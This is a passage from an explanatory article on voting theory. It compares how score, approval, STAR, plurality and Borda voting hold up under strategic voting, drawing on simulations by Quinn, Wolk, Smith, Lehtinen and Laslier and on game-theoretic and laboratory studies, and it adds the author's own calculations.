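Score and approval voting do even better in *A Satisficing Voter Model*, an online simulator that adapts Quinn's strategies. Both become almost perfect when all voters are strategic and well informed. Its author warns that this needs more investigation because it might be a bug. Even without a bug, a very convenient electorate could explain the result. The simulator spreads voters evenly over a square, and in its standard setting, utility falls with the square of the straight-line distance to a candidate. In a large electorate of this kind, the candidate nearest the centre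 is both the Condorcet winner and the utilitarian winner. Strategic approval voters will then elect this candidate if a poll puts them in the top two.

### What did the 2023 study add?

Wolk and colleagues tested a revised version of Quinn's model on 10,000 electorates, with six candidates and 5,001 voters in each. Their rules included plurality, approval and STAR voting, but not ordinary score voting. In STAR voting, voters score candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff. Each ballot counts as one full vote for whichever finalist it scores higher.

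Under STAR, exaggerating the gap between the finalists gives a voter no extra influence in the runoff. A voter who scores them 4 and 3 has as much influence there as one who scores them 5 and 0. In the terms used earlier, everyone who scores the finalists differently has a weight of 1 between them. Exaggeration can still affect who reaches the runoff. Because score voting has no runoff, good results for STAR can't be taken as good results for score voting.

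The study replaced Quinn's election-specific polls with an approval poll for all the rules. Respondents supported candidates who were at least 70% of the way from an average candidate to their favourite, and the results had a typical error of 5 percentage points. Voters then estimated each candidate's chance of winning. Strategic approval voters approved every candidate whose utility was above the average for all candidates, weighted by those chances. Plurality voters considered both how much they liked each candidate and that candidate's chance of winning.

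STAR voting and a Condorcet method had the highest VSE. Approval voting also did notably well when voters behaved in the way that suited it best. Results improved under plurality, approval and STAR voting when voters took the poll into account, but honest voting gave better results under the Condorcet method and instant-runoff voting. The improvements agree with Quinn's earlier finding that informed strategy can benefit the whole electorate.

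The researchers repeated the simulations with impartial culture and with spatial models based on two or three equally important issues. They also varied the number of candidates from 3 to 12 and tried a poll with no errors. They describe all the results as "broadly similar" and report no major change in the order of the rules. They did not include ordinary score voting, so the results don't show whether how it compares with approval voting depends on correlation.

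The VSE results also cover electorates in which everyone uses the same general approach. Wolk and colleagues did simulate strategic factions, but they measured how much a faction's members gain rather than how satisfied the electorate is.

### Where do honest voters draw the line?

The result for honest approval voting depends heavily on where voters set their cut-off. In Smith's uncorrelated electorate, VSE is 86.3% when voters approve every candidate above their own average, but 67.6% when they approve only their favourite, which makes the election equivalent to plurality. This difference of almost 19 points is much larger than the gap of about 10 points between honest score voting and honest approval voting.

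In Quinn's clustered electorates, by contrast, approving everyone above average wasn't the best honest behaviour. The results improved slightly when up to 70% of voters approved only their favourite, and strategy then did less harm. This is likely because clusters often contain several acceptable candidates, and one or two very unpopular opponents can lower a voter's average. Many voters who use the average as their cut-off would then approve both frontrunners, as in the electorate with similar frontrunners in the previous section. Voters who approve only one candidate are less likely to leave their strongest preference off the ballot.

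Wolk and colleagues use an honest cut-off that lies between these two behaviours. With a higher cut-off, fewer voters approve both frontrunners, but more approve neither. Whether raising it helps depends on how popular the frontrunners are.

Correlation also affects the choice between score voting and rules other than approval and plurality. In 2008 and 2009, Smith found that score voting produced less regret than any ranked rule in elections with random, uncorrelated utilities. He then moved to models based on political issues, and reported that score voting was optimal for honest voters if each issue had only two possible positions. If positions lay on a continuous scale, Condorcet methods did better, and became optimal in the limit. He warned that these results "depend sensitively on the precise definition of the underlying model". His claim that score voting is best in all 144 kinds of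 electorate is therefore strong evidence about those electorates, but much weaker evidence about electorates in general.

### How far have other people checked these results?

The results for honest voters are the most reliable. *Election Simulator 3000*, a software library, can reproduce a graph from Merrill's 1984 study and a table that Weber published in 1977. Weber's measure of effectiveness, like VSE, compares a rule's average result with those of a random winner and the best candidate. For three candidates, the library gives 75.1% for plurality and 86.5% for the Borda count. Smith's regrets for 20 voters convert to 76.1% and 86.6% on the same measure. The two programs therefore give nearly the same results for honest voters with uncorrelated utilities.

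Not all newer programs test strategy. In *Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026), all voters support the candidate closest to their views on two political dimensions. Its results therefore apply only to honest voting and can't be used to judge whether one-sided exaggeration harms score voting more than approval or plurality.

There is more agreement about strategic voters' ballots than about the outcomes. Independent programs have confirmed that polls can make strategy beneficial, but they use Quinn's measure, and one also uses his strategies. In the discussion that Kearns began, Smith suggested that he and Quinn each extend their own program to reproduce the other's results, but said he doubted this would happen. The results for one-sided strategy are the least tested, since Smith's summary has no numbers and later programs mostly make all voters honest or all voters strategic.

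Several of the researchers also campaign for particular rules. Smith runs a website that promotes score voting. Wolk is the executive director of the Equal Vote Coalition, which advocates STAR voting, and the 2023 paper declares this as a conflict of interest. Quinn was vice chair of the Center for Election Science when his 2017 study appeared and joined Equal Vote's board in 2020. The results haven't always matched the researchers' hopes, though. According to the 2023 paper, Quinn began his simulations before he became an active supporter of STAR voting and expected them to favour median-based rules such as majority judgment.

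## What happens when the strategic faction also feels more or less strongly?

Strategic votes partly cancel out when strategic voters are spread evenly across the electorate. They may not cancel out if only one faction is strategic, and the damage may also depend on how strongly that faction feels. The philosopher Aki Lehtinen simulated both possibilities for approval and plurality voting. *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (2008) compared entirely honest electorates with entirely strategic ones. *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* (2010) used the same model but made only some groups of voters strategic.

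### Lehtinen's model

There are three candidates, x, y and z, and six possible rankings. Each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six, so first choices split almost evenly. The 2008 study used 2,000 elections per setting with 2,001 voters each, and the 2010 study used 1,000 elections with 2,000 voters.

The computer draws three random utilities between 0 and 1 for each voter. The highest goes to the voter's favourite and the lowest to their least liked candidate. The second choice lies between the two, and a parameter C, which ranges from 1 down to 0.5, controls how far up. In the table, r is a random number between 0 and 1.

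| Voter's second choice | Position between worst (0) and best (1) | Average if C = 1 | Average if C = 0.75 | Average if C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 − C × r | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| z | r | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y | C × r | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Lowering C doesn't change any voter's ranking, but it makes x a more acceptable second choice and y a less acceptable one. Voters who rank the candidates z, x, y then prefer z to x only mildly, while those who rank them x, y, z prefer x to y strongly. How strongly voters feel is then correlated with how they rank the candidates.

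On average, x's utility exceeds z's by (1 − C)/12 per voter. When C is 0.75, this lead is about 0.021, more than twice its typical chance variation in an electorate of 2,000. When C is 0.75 or lower, x is nearly always the utilitarian winner, although no more voters rank x first than rank z first.

Strategic voters also need beliefs about the race. Each voter receives an estimate of every candidate's share of the vote in an honest election under the same rule. The estimates contain random errors, typically between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points in the 2010 study. The voter then works out how likely each pair of candidates is to be in a near-tie for first place. Lehtinen's formula simplifies to

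near-tie weight = 2Φ(−gap / 2σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the gap is the distance between the expected leader and the weaker candidate in the pair, and σ measures how uncertain the voter is. These weights go into the expected-gain calculation described earlier, and a strategic plurality voter votes for the candidate with the highest expected gain.

Suppose a voter expects the leader to finish two points ahead of the second candidate and four points ahead of the third, and σ is 0.9 points. The near-tie weight is 0.27 for the top two and 0.026 for either pair that includes the third. The voter's best ballot then depends on where their favourite stands:

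- A supporter of the third candidate deserts to their second choice under plurality if that candidate is at least 25% of the way up their scale. Under approval voting, they approve their second choice as well as their favourite if it is at least 9% of the way up.
- A supporter of one of the top two, whose second choice is the other, stays with their favourite under plurality. Under approval voting, they approve the rival only if it is at least 91% of the way up.

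An honest approval voter uses the average-utility cut-off, and so approves a second choice that is more than 50% of the way up.

### When everyone is strategic

Plurality does badly under honest voting when C is low, because first choices don't reflect x's broad appeal and x wins only about a third of the time. Strategic voting raised plurality's utilitarian efficiency from about 35% to as much as 95%.

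Lehtinen attributes this improvement to what he calls counterbalancing, in which strategic votes for a candidate offset the votes lost when that candidate's own supporters vote for someone else. With the 25% threshold from the example and C at 0.75, all voters who think their favourite is running third and whose second choice is x will switch to x. Three quarters of such voters will switch if their second choice is z, and two thirds if it is y. All three candidates lose some supporters, but x gains more than it loses and y loses more than it gains. Although a plurality ballot can't record how strongly a voter feels, that strength affects whether the voter deserts their favourite.

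Approval voting did well with honest or strategic voters, and its efficiency was often close to 100%. Honest approval ballots here contain some information about strength of feeling. With C at 0.5, all honest voters who rank x second approve x, half of those who rank z second approve z, and none of those who rank y second approve y. In one version of the simulation, strategic voters received estimates based only on first choices. About 87% of those who ranked x second also approved x, compared with 50% for z and 12% for y, so strategic voting kept most of the honest pattern.

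Better information about the race can make approval voting less accurate. When the estimates came from honest approval ballots, voters could see that y was trailing and x and z were the frontrunners. Almost all of y's supporters then approved their second choice, whether they liked that candidate a lot or a little. Supporters of z who rather liked x stopped approving x. As a result, z sometimes won. In the extreme case, approval voting becomes a majority vote between x and z, and since equal numbers of voters prefer each, x's broader appeal no longer helps.

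However, information about strength of feeling helped plurality. Lehtinen added candidates' total utilities to the voters' estimates and assumed that nobody would abandon their favourite for a second choice they rated less than 20% of the way up their scale. Both rules then did very well. He thinks such a threshold is realistic, since a voter is unlikely to abandon a favourite for someone they barely prefer to the worst candidate.

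C changes how voters feel about their second choices but not how much they have at stake overall. To test whether stakes mattered, Lehtinen widened the whole utility scale of voters who ranked x second and narrowed that of voters who ranked y second, then did the reverse. The efficiencies changed, but strategic voting remained relatively beneficial. The result therefore doesn't depend on a particular way of comparing utilities between people, at least when everyone is strategic.

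### When only one faction is strategic

In the 2010 study, Lehtinen first made a randomly chosen half of the voters strategic. The results were milder versions of the earlier ones, and approval voting stayed ahead. Approval voting's efficiency was roughly between 50% and 100% across values of C, while plurality's was roughly 30% to 70%. Lehtinen then made all the first-choice supporters of one candidate strategic and kept everyone else honest.

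The table gives the approximate percentage of voters expected to vote for each candidate when C is 0.75. The figures are calculated from Lehtinen's formulas and are not his simulation results. For approval voting, the calculation assumes that strategic voters correctly see x and z as the frontrunners. For plurality, where honest support is almost level, it assumes that a third of strategic voters think their favourite is running third and that they use the 25% threshold.

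| Strategic voters | Approval: x | Approval: z | Plurality: x | Plurality: y | Plurality: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Supporters of x | 55.6 | 41.7 | 25.5 | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Supporters of y | 61.1 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 23.6 | 37.5 |
| Supporters of z | 44.4 | 50.0 | 38.9 | 37.0 | 24.1 |
| Everyone | 50.0 | 50.0 | 36.6 | 31.0 | 32.4 |

Under approval voting, y gets 44.4% in every row.

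If only x's supporters are strategic, approval voting does especially well. Those who rank z second stop approving z, which increases x's lead over z. Under plurality, when x is the utilitarian winner, strategic voting by the same group can only do harm. Some of them wrongly think x is in third place and vote for someone else, and no voters from other factions switch to x to replace the lost votes.

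If only y's supporters are strategic, the two rules are closer. Under approval voting, x's lead over z halves, from 5.6 points to 2.8, because y's supporters no longer distinguish a second choice they like from one they tolerate. Lehtinen attributes the change to y's supporters giving fewer second approvals, but his 2008 account implies that they would give more once they saw that y was trailing. The lead is the same either way, as long as they treat x and z alike. Plurality does about as well as it did with randomly chosen strategic voters.

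The worst case for approval voting is when only z's supporters are strategic. Half of them rank x second, and two thirds of those approve x when everyone is honest. When they stop approving x, x falls from 55.6% to 44.4%. x's honest supporters still approve z whenever z is more than halfway up their scale, so z stays at 50% and wins. In the simulations, z almost always won in this setting. In the calculation, x ties z only near C = 0.5, where all of y's supporters who rank x second approve x.

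Plurality does better in this setting than in the other two. Strategic supporters of z can only take votes away from z, and more of them switch to x than to y. Still, plurality's efficiency stayed below about 70% in all three settings. It lost less efficiency to concentrated strategy than approval voting did, but it started from a much lower level.

Plurality also had what Lehtinen calls a "catastrophe" when he made everyone strategic except the voters whose second choice was x, because the only voters who might have switched to x never did. Approval voting did well there, since many of these honest voters also approved x. Combinations that helped one of the two rules generally hurt the other.

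To compare the rules overall, he picked two of the six rankings at random and made only the voters who held them strategic. Plurality's efficiency was somewhat higher than approval voting's. When voters also knew the candidates' total utilities, plurality improved considerably, while approval voting's efficiency remained relatively low. He concludes that approval voting is better when strategic voters are spread randomly and that plurality is more robust when they are concentrated in particular groups.

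### Does strategy pay the faction that uses it?

Under plurality, the supporters of x who desert mostly hurt themselves, because x would be more likely to win if they voted honestly. Lehtinen argues that they would stop if they learned that nobody else was being strategic. In another harmful setting, where only voters who ranked y second were strategic, he found that those voters would also usually have done better with honest ballots.

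Strategic supporters of z under approval voting have no such reason to stop. Their favourite wins, and learning that the others are honest would encourage them. This is the familiar worry that unequal manipulation lets one group gain while everybody else loses, and Lehtinen accepts it as an argument against approval voting.

The voters who cause this result feel less strongly about it than those on the other side. On a scale from worst to best, voters who rank the candidates z, x, y put x an average of 0.375 below z when C is 0.75, while voters who rank them x, z, y put z 0.5 below x. Strategic voting hides this difference, which an honest election would reflect. The reverse happened in the lukewarm-majority example, where the side that cast extreme ballots had the stronger preference.

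Each defeat of x loses fairly little utility on average, although utilitarian efficiency counts it as a complete failure. Electing z instead of x loses about 0.02 of utility per voter when C is 0.75, and about 0.04 even when C is 0.5. But there isn't much utility to lose in this electorate. Since z's average utility is midway between those of x and y, always electing z is no better than choosing the winner at random.

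Two other studies found similar patterns. According to *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, Chen and Yang modelled open primaries, in which members of party B can help choose party A's candidate. The outcome was worst when only B's voters were strategic and best when everyone was, because A's voters responded by supporting a more moderate candidate. Lu and colleagues studied a group of manipulators under the Borda count, using a model fitted to votes from the Irish constituency of Dublin West. The group could often change the winner, but the honest voters never lost more than 5% of their welfare. Manipulation was more likely to succeed for a candidate who already had broad support among the honest voters.

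### How general is the result?

In the model, as many voters prefer z to x as prefer x to z, so x's entire advantage comes from voters who honestly show that they find x acceptable. A strategic faction can easily remove that advantage. If x also had a solid majority over z, approval voting could withstand more strategy. Lehtinen acknowledges in his 2008 study that his assumptions make elections closer than most real ones.

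Lehtinen's definition of factions also favours plurality. He groups voters by first choice, so z's strategic supporters already vote for z when they are honest, and strategy can only move their votes to another candidate. Under the definition of one-sided strategy given at the start, the strategic faction would include everyone who prefers z to x, which adds the voters who rank the candidates y, z, x. If the whole faction votes for z while the other side stays honest, z wins the plurality election with 50% of the vote to x's 33%. Plurality is robust in Lehtinen's settings partly because nobody organises the added voters to switch from y to z.

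The analysis also assumes a fixed cut-off for honest approval, but a stricter cut-off still lets z win under approval voting when z's supporters are strategic. Suppose honest voters approve a second choice only if it is at least 70% of the way up their scale. With C at 0.75, x leads z by 3.3 points when everyone is honest and trails by 3.3 when z's supporters are strategic, compared with a lead and deficit of 5.6 points under the midpoint cut-off. The result would change if honest voters chose different cut-offs for different candidates, or if x's supporters set their cut-off between the two frontrunners.

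In the model, voters' estimates reflect honest support and not who plans to be strategic, so supporters of x go on approving z even when z's side has stopped approving x. If x's supporters knew this, they might stop approving z too. With C at 0.75 and the midpoint cut-off, and with y's supporters still honest, z would then fall from 50% to 41.7%, behind x at 44.4%, but x would only tie with y. So when voters learn more, x's supporters may stop hurting themselves under plurality, while the outcome under approval voting depends on whether x's side responds before the election.

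Lehtinen also calls his settings unrealistic, because every voter with a given ranking behaves the same way. He sees no particular reason for strategic voters to be concentrated in one faction, and says the results may therefore be less damaging to approval voting than they look. We would need evidence about real voters to settle this.

### What does this suggest about score voting?

Neither study simulated score voting, but the way voters fill in their ballots suggests that the mechanism that defeats x under approval voting should work under score voting too. Strategic voters treat the candidates the same way under both rules, and honest ballots differ only in whether they round the second choice's position up or down.

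We repeat the calculation for normalised score ballots, again with C at 0.75 and strategic voters who see x and z as the frontrunners. The table gives each candidate's average score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Strategic voters | Score: x | Score: z | Lead of x under score | Lead of x under approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.2 | 50.0 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Supporters of x | 54.2 | 41.7 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
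| Supporters of y | 60.4 | 58.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Supporters of z | 43.8 | 50.0 | −6.3 | −5.6 |
| Everyone | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

Score and approval voting behave almost identically. Score voting is slightly more vulnerable when z's supporters are strategic, because all those who rank x second had been giving x some points and now give none. With C at 0.5, x still loses the score election by about four points, while the approval election is a tie. The honest weights among voters who prefer x to z are also close, at 0.71 under score voting and 0.72 under approval voting, compared with 0.67 under plurality. All three are below 1, so if everyone who prefers z to x is strategic, z wins under any of the rules.

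In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen makes a similar argument in words. He thinks strategy would turn score voting into "bullet voting", in which people give the maximum score to one candidate and zero to the rest, so the rule might reveal less about strength of feeling than plurality does. For instance, in Arrow's three-voter example, the two voters who score P at 1 and Q at 0.9 have no reason to help Q if R can't win. If they cut Q's score to 0 and the third voter cuts P's to 0, P wins instead of Q.

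This argument is correct that strategic score ballots no longer show whether a voter prefers one frontrunner to the other mildly or strongly. It goes too far if it means that strategic voters would always support only one candidate, because supporters of a trailing candidate do best by also giving full marks to their preferred frontrunner.

The Borda count suggests that score voting might hold up better. With three candidates, it gives a voter's second choice a middle score, which strategic voters can raise or lower. *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) simulated it with 201 voters. Strategic voting raised efficiency in most settings, and efficiency fell only a little when voters with one of the six rankings stayed honest. Lehtinen explains that strategic votes from people with the same ranking partly offset one another, because some raise their second choice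 when they think their favourite has no chance, while others lower it when they see it as the main threat.

Strategic score voters can also raise or lower a middle candidate's score, so the same offsetting could happen within a faction. But that study kept only one of the six groups honest at a time, which is a much milder test than having only one candidate's supporters vote strategically. The offsetting also requires faction members to disagree about who can win, and Lehtinen considers it unlikely when voters have exact information. If z's supporters all know that x is the candidate to beat, none of them has a reason to raise x's score.

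## What changes when all voters value the same quality in candidates?

In Lehtinen's electorate, x led z only by being a more acceptable second choice, so one strategic faction was enough to defeat x. A candidate whom most voters recognise as more competent has a sturdier lead. To model this, we can split each utility into two parts:

utility of candidate i to voter v = common quality of i + v's taste for i.

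Tastes vary independently from voter to voter, so in a large electorate they average out and the utilitarian winner is the candidate with the highest quality.

### When quality separates the frontrunners

Suppose candidates A, B and C have qualities d, 0 and −d, and voters' tastes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If all of B's supporters vote strategically and all of A's vote honestly, A stays ahead of B when the honest weight w exceeds n_B/n_A. The table compares this threshold with the actual weights for normalised score ballots and for approval ballots with a cut-off at each voter's average utility.

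| d | Correlation between two voters' utilities | Voters who prefer A to B | Weight A needs | w, plurality | w, approval | w, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 57% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 64% | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 76% | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 92% | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

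Common quality doesn't strengthen honest score ballots and eventually reduces their weight, because voters increasingly agree that C belongs at the bottom and B in the middle. But B loses supporters much faster than A's ballots lose weight. Under score and approval voting, A becomes safe once d passes about 0.34, when roughly 60% of voters prefer A. Under plurality, A becomes safe at just under 0.25.

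Exaggeration also increasingly helps the better candidate. When d is 1, three quarters of the voters who might exaggerate the difference between A and B would do so in A's favour. If everybody exaggerates, A wins by 76% to 24%.

The individual part of a utility might also be an error of judgement rather than a taste. Suppose 101 jurors all want the better of two candidates, whose qualities differ by 0.25, and each juror misjudges both candidates by a typical error of 1. A single juror picks the better candidate 57% of the time. Adding up the jurors' raw scores picks the better candidate 96% of the time, because errors in one direction cancel errors in the other. If all the jurors exaggerate, the count becomes a majority vote, which loses a little information and is right 92% of the time.

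### When quality only sets a third candidate apart

Voters can agree closely with one another without giving A any lead. Suppose A and B are of equal quality and C is worse by 5. The correlation between two voters' utilities is 0.85, higher than any in the table, but it comes entirely from their shared dislike of C. The honest weight between A and B is about 0.20 under score voting, 0.04 under approval voting, and almost 1 under plurality. A would need a lead of more than 5 to 1 to be safe in a score election, and the common quality gives A no lead. This is another version of the earlier electorate with similar frontrunners.

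So we can't tell much about how exposed score voting is to strategy from a high correlation between voters unless we also know which candidates they agree about. Quinn draws a related distinction in the summary of his simulations, calling score voting great when voters share the same goals and only need to find the candidate who will best carry them out, but vulnerable to strategy in more contentious elections, including most political ones. His simulations covered only contentious elections, so they don't test his claim about voters with shared goals. David Eppstein, a computer scientist who otherwise argues against score voting, makes a similar exception for panels seeking a joint judgement.

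### Laslier's four kinds of electorate

Laslier (2010), in *In Silico Voting Experiments*, simulated elections both with and without a shared aim. Besides impartial culture and a spatial model, he used two other kinds of preferences:

- In *Rousseauist* electorates, named after Rousseau's idea of a general will, the candidates have a true order of merit, and voters disagree only because they make mistakes. Mistakes are likelier between candidates of similar merit. At the main setting, a voter judges two neighbours in the true order correctly 60% of the time, and candidates four places apart 87% of the time.
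- *Distributive* electorates have nothing in common. Each candidate offers a different division of a cake, and each voter cares only about their own slice.

Plurality voters in the study are always honest. Laslier left out strategic plurality because its results would depend too much on what voters believed at the start. He also left plurality out of the Rousseauist case, where mistakes can make a voter's preferences circular, leaving no favourite. Approval voters are always strategic and follow his rule of comparing each candidate with the expected winner. They vote in five rounds, responding first to an announced ranking of the candidates and then to the result of the previous round.

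The table gives results for 11 voters and five candidates, with the range over the five rounds for approval voting.

| Electorate | Measure | Honest plurality | Strategic approval | Honest Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseauist | Average true rank of the winner (1 is best) | – | 1.24–1.44 | 1.12 |
| Impartial culture | Elects the honest Borda winner | 59% | 68–77% | 100% |
| Distributive, unequal shares | Inequality of the winning division (Gini index) | 0.47 | 0.34–0.35 | 0.32 |
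| Spatial, one issue | Elects the Condorcet winner | 53% | 100% | 78% |

Plurality led to a more unequal distribution than a random choice would. With 99 voters and 15 candidates, the Gini index under plurality rose to 0.57, compared with 0.42 for a random choice. This is because a candidate who wants to be the favourite of several voters has to promise them large slices and leave little for everyone else.

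Approval voting's perfect score in the spatial case is weaker evidence than it seems. Laslier's voters first respond to a ranking that already has the Condorcet winner on top, and under his strategic voting rule, a Condorcet winner who is on top always stays there. The table also compares honest plurality voters with strategic approval voters, so part of the difference might come from voter behaviour rather than the voting systems.

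The Rousseauist row is the most useful for score voting. We again use Borda to stand in for honest score voting and approval for strategic score voting. On that assumption, a panel with shared aims would choose a candidate ranked 1.12 on average if its members scored honestly, and between 1.24 and 1.44 on average if they all exaggerated. Both results are close to the best possible.

Strategic Borda voting was much worse. With 15 candidates, the first round of strategy elected a candidate with an average rank of 14.41, close to the worst. Borda voters must fill every place on the ballot, so moving the main rival to the bottom lifts weak candidates into second place. If everybody votes this way in a four-candidate election, the worst candidate wins when more than a third of the voters mistake the second best for the best. Score voters can give 0 to both the rival and the weak candidates, so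 their strategy need not produce this result.

### Can a richer ballot hurt voters who share an aim?

Laslier's voters follow a fixed rule. Game theorists have instead asked how voters would act if they shared an aim but had different information, and all knew this.

*Approval Voting and Scoring Rules with Common Values* (Ahn and Oliveros, 2016) assumes three candidates and several possible states of the world. Every voter gets the same utility from a given candidate in a given state, but nobody knows which state is true. Each voter receives a private signal about the state and then votes. The result relies on Andrew McLennan's 1998 observation that if everyone has the same utility, the best possible plan for the group must be an equilibrium. If one voter could gain by departing from the plan, everyone would gain, so the plan wouldn't have been the best one.

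Voters using approval voting can copy any plan that works under plurality by each approving one candidate, so their best plan must be at least as good. This gives the paper's main theorem for electorates of any size, which is that the best equilibrium under approval voting is at least as good as any equilibrium under plurality. It is also at least as good as any equilibrium under negative voting, in which each voter votes against one candidate.

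Some rules give a middle candidate part of a point. Ahn and Oliveros prove that if voters can make the chance of electing the wrong candidate under such a rule shrink to zero as the electorate grows, they can also do so in equilibrium under approval voting. As in Nuñez and Laslier's proof, voters can replace each ballot that gives part of a point with a mixture of approval ballots that leaves the expected totals unchanged.

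Ahn and Oliveros don't cover score voting, but their first argument extends to it directly. Every approval ballot is also a legal score ballot, so when voters share an aim, the best equilibrium under score voting is at least as good as the best one under approval voting.

The voters might still settle on a bad equilibrium. Xia (2016), in *Quantitative Extensions of the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Strategic Agents*, analyzed plurality in a model with m candidates and voters who share an aim. Honest voting is an equilibrium in this model, and a large electorate voting honestly will almost certainly elect the best candidate. But there are also equilibria in which the chance of electing the best candidate is as low as 1 in m.

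### A divided majority

Political elections usually involve some real conflict between voters as well. *One Person, Many Votes* (Bouton and Castanheira, 2012) includes both shared values and conflict. A majority prefers both A and B to C, and a minority supports C. The majority voters would all agree on whether A or B is better if they knew the facts, but they have different information, so some lean towards A and others towards B. They need to pool what they know and avoid splitting their votes, which could elect C.

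According to the main theorem, when the shared part of voters' preferences is strong enough, approval voting has only one equilibrium in a large electorate. In that equilibrium, the winner is the candidate the majority would choose with full information. Plurality has several equilibria, including some in which the majority unites behind A or B regardless of the evidence.

The proof depends on each majority voter thinking they might be wrong about A and B, and so not wanting either to get too far ahead before other voters' information counts. If A and B are out of balance, or C is a threat, these voters approve both. Once A and B are level and C is well behind, they approve only the one they think is better, and those single approvals reveal the information that decides the election. According to an earlier version of the paper, Bouton and Castanheira (2008), the result still holds if a small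 enough share of the majority has preferences that no evidence could change. If voters have no doubt, there can again be several equilibria.

*Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer, 2013) tested the idea in the laboratory with 432 people in groups of 12. In each of 100 rounds, the computer secretly chose a red or a blue jar, and each person saw one ball from it. In the basic version, the ball matched the jar two thirds of the time. The group then voted on red, blue or gray, with the computer adding 7 or 9 votes for gray. Everyone in the group earned 200 cents if the winner matched the jar, 110 if the other colour won and 20 if gray won.

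Groups earned more under approval voting than under plurality in every version. In the last 50 rounds, they averaged 184 cents against 139 when gray had 7 votes, and 169 against 148 when it had 9. When gray had 9 votes, all six plurality groups eventually stopped using their information and voted for a single colour, though some took more than 60 rounds to do so. People also made fewer strategic mistakes under approval voting, although it offered them more choices. They approved both colours less often than the theory predicted (24% of the time rather than 36%, and 52% rather than 70%), partly because some always approved both colours while others always approved only one. Bouton and colleagues showed that this division of labour can be an equilibrium, and a better one than when everybody follows the same strategy.

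### How would score voting do in the same experiment?

The experiment didn't include score voting, but we can calculate its results from the same payoffs. A person who sees a red ball expects 170 cents if red wins (two thirds of 200 plus one third of 110), 140 if blue wins and 20 if gray wins. Normalised to run from 0 to 10, that person's honest ballot gives 10 to red, 8 to blue and 0 to gray. A person who sees a blue ball gives 10 to blue and 8 to red.

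If everyone scores honestly, the colour that more people saw always wins. Gray can never win, because it gets at most the equivalent of 9 full votes and the winner gets at least 10.8. Nobody could do better even if they saw all 12 balls, so by McLennan's argument honest scoring is also an equilibrium.

Suppose voters who see blue balls exaggerate, giving 10 to blue and 0 to red, while voters who see red balls stay honest. If the jar is red, a typical draw is eight red balls and four blue. Red gets 8 full votes and blue gets 10.4, so the wrong colour wins. The table gives the chance of electing the right colour. The figures for plurality and for approval voting in equilibrium follow Bouton and colleagues, and the others come from this calculation.

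| Rule and behaviour | 7 votes for gray | 9 votes for gray |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, honest | 73% | 29% |
| Plurality, everyone on one colour | 50% | 50% |
| Approval, honest (average-utility cut-off) | 50% | 50% |
| Approval, equilibrium with a common strategy | 82% | 73% |
| Score, honest | 88% | 88% |
| Score, one colour's side exaggerates | 56% | 56% |

Score voting goes from the best result in the table to one barely better than a coin toss. It falls below honest plurality with 7 votes for gray but stays well above it with 9. Approval voting also does badly if one side withdraws its second approval while the other honestly approves both colours, because the strategic side then nearly always wins and is right only half the time.

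The exaggerators lose money too, since everyone is paid for the same result. An exaggerated ballot counts as much as five honest ones in the choice between red and blue, even though the voter has seen only one ball. A voter who understood this would go back to scoring honestly. Voters who share an aim therefore have no motive to exaggerate, provided they trust the others' judgement about as much as their own. A faction that overrates its own judgement may still exaggerate, and can do as much damage as a selfish one.

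### Rankings scattered around a shared order

The *Mallows model* is a standard way to generate voters who broadly agree. It starts from a reference order, which can be thought of as the true order of merit. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φᵏ, where k is the number of pairs of candidates it puts in the opposite order to the reference, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. With three candidates and φ at 0.5, 38% of voters hold the reference order, 19% hold each of the two rankings with one pair reversed, and 5% hold the reverse of the reference order. As φ approaches 1, the model approaches impartial culture, and as φ approaches 0, nearly all voters hold the reference order.

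*Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* compares 15 voting rules under nine voter models, including this one. Each rule assigns a fixed number of points to each place on a ranked ballot. The rules include plurality, Borda and versions of approval voting in which everybody approves the same number of candidates. Most of the elections have 10 voters, one of whom knows how the others will vote and casts the best possible ballot in response. The main measure of welfare is the winner's average position in the voters' true rankings.

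The manipulator usually lowered welfare, but which rule did best depended on how much the voters agreed. In impartial culture, Borda was still the best rule or nearly the best. With spatial preferences on one or two issues and more than about a dozen candidates, approving the top half of the field did best. When rankings were scattered around one shared order with φ at 0.5, plurality and other top-heavy rules did best. One such rule gives five candidates 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. With this much agreement, the best candidate is near the top of most ballots and builds a lead that one person can't remove. Top-heavy rules did poorly again when rankings were scattered around two different orders, as they might be in an electorate with two camps.

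The clearest case came from the rankings of real figure-skating judges in an event with 30 entries, where one skater was best by every measure. A manipulative judge could not defeat that skater under plurality, but could under Borda until there were about 50 judges. Under Borda, a judge who honestly ranks the best skater first and a rival second adds one point to the best skater's lead over that rival, while a manipulator who ranks the rival first and the best skater last subtracts 29.

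These results apply to score voting only indirectly, because score voters choose their own points. One judge who exaggerates has as much power as under Borda if the honest judges spread their scores evenly over the 30 skaters, but much less if they score the best skater far above the rest. In a panel of ten, one judge is a tenth of the electorate, so even strong agreement about who is best protects the winner only if the honest judges score that skater clearly above the others.

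## How do correlated preferences change the incentive to vote strategically?

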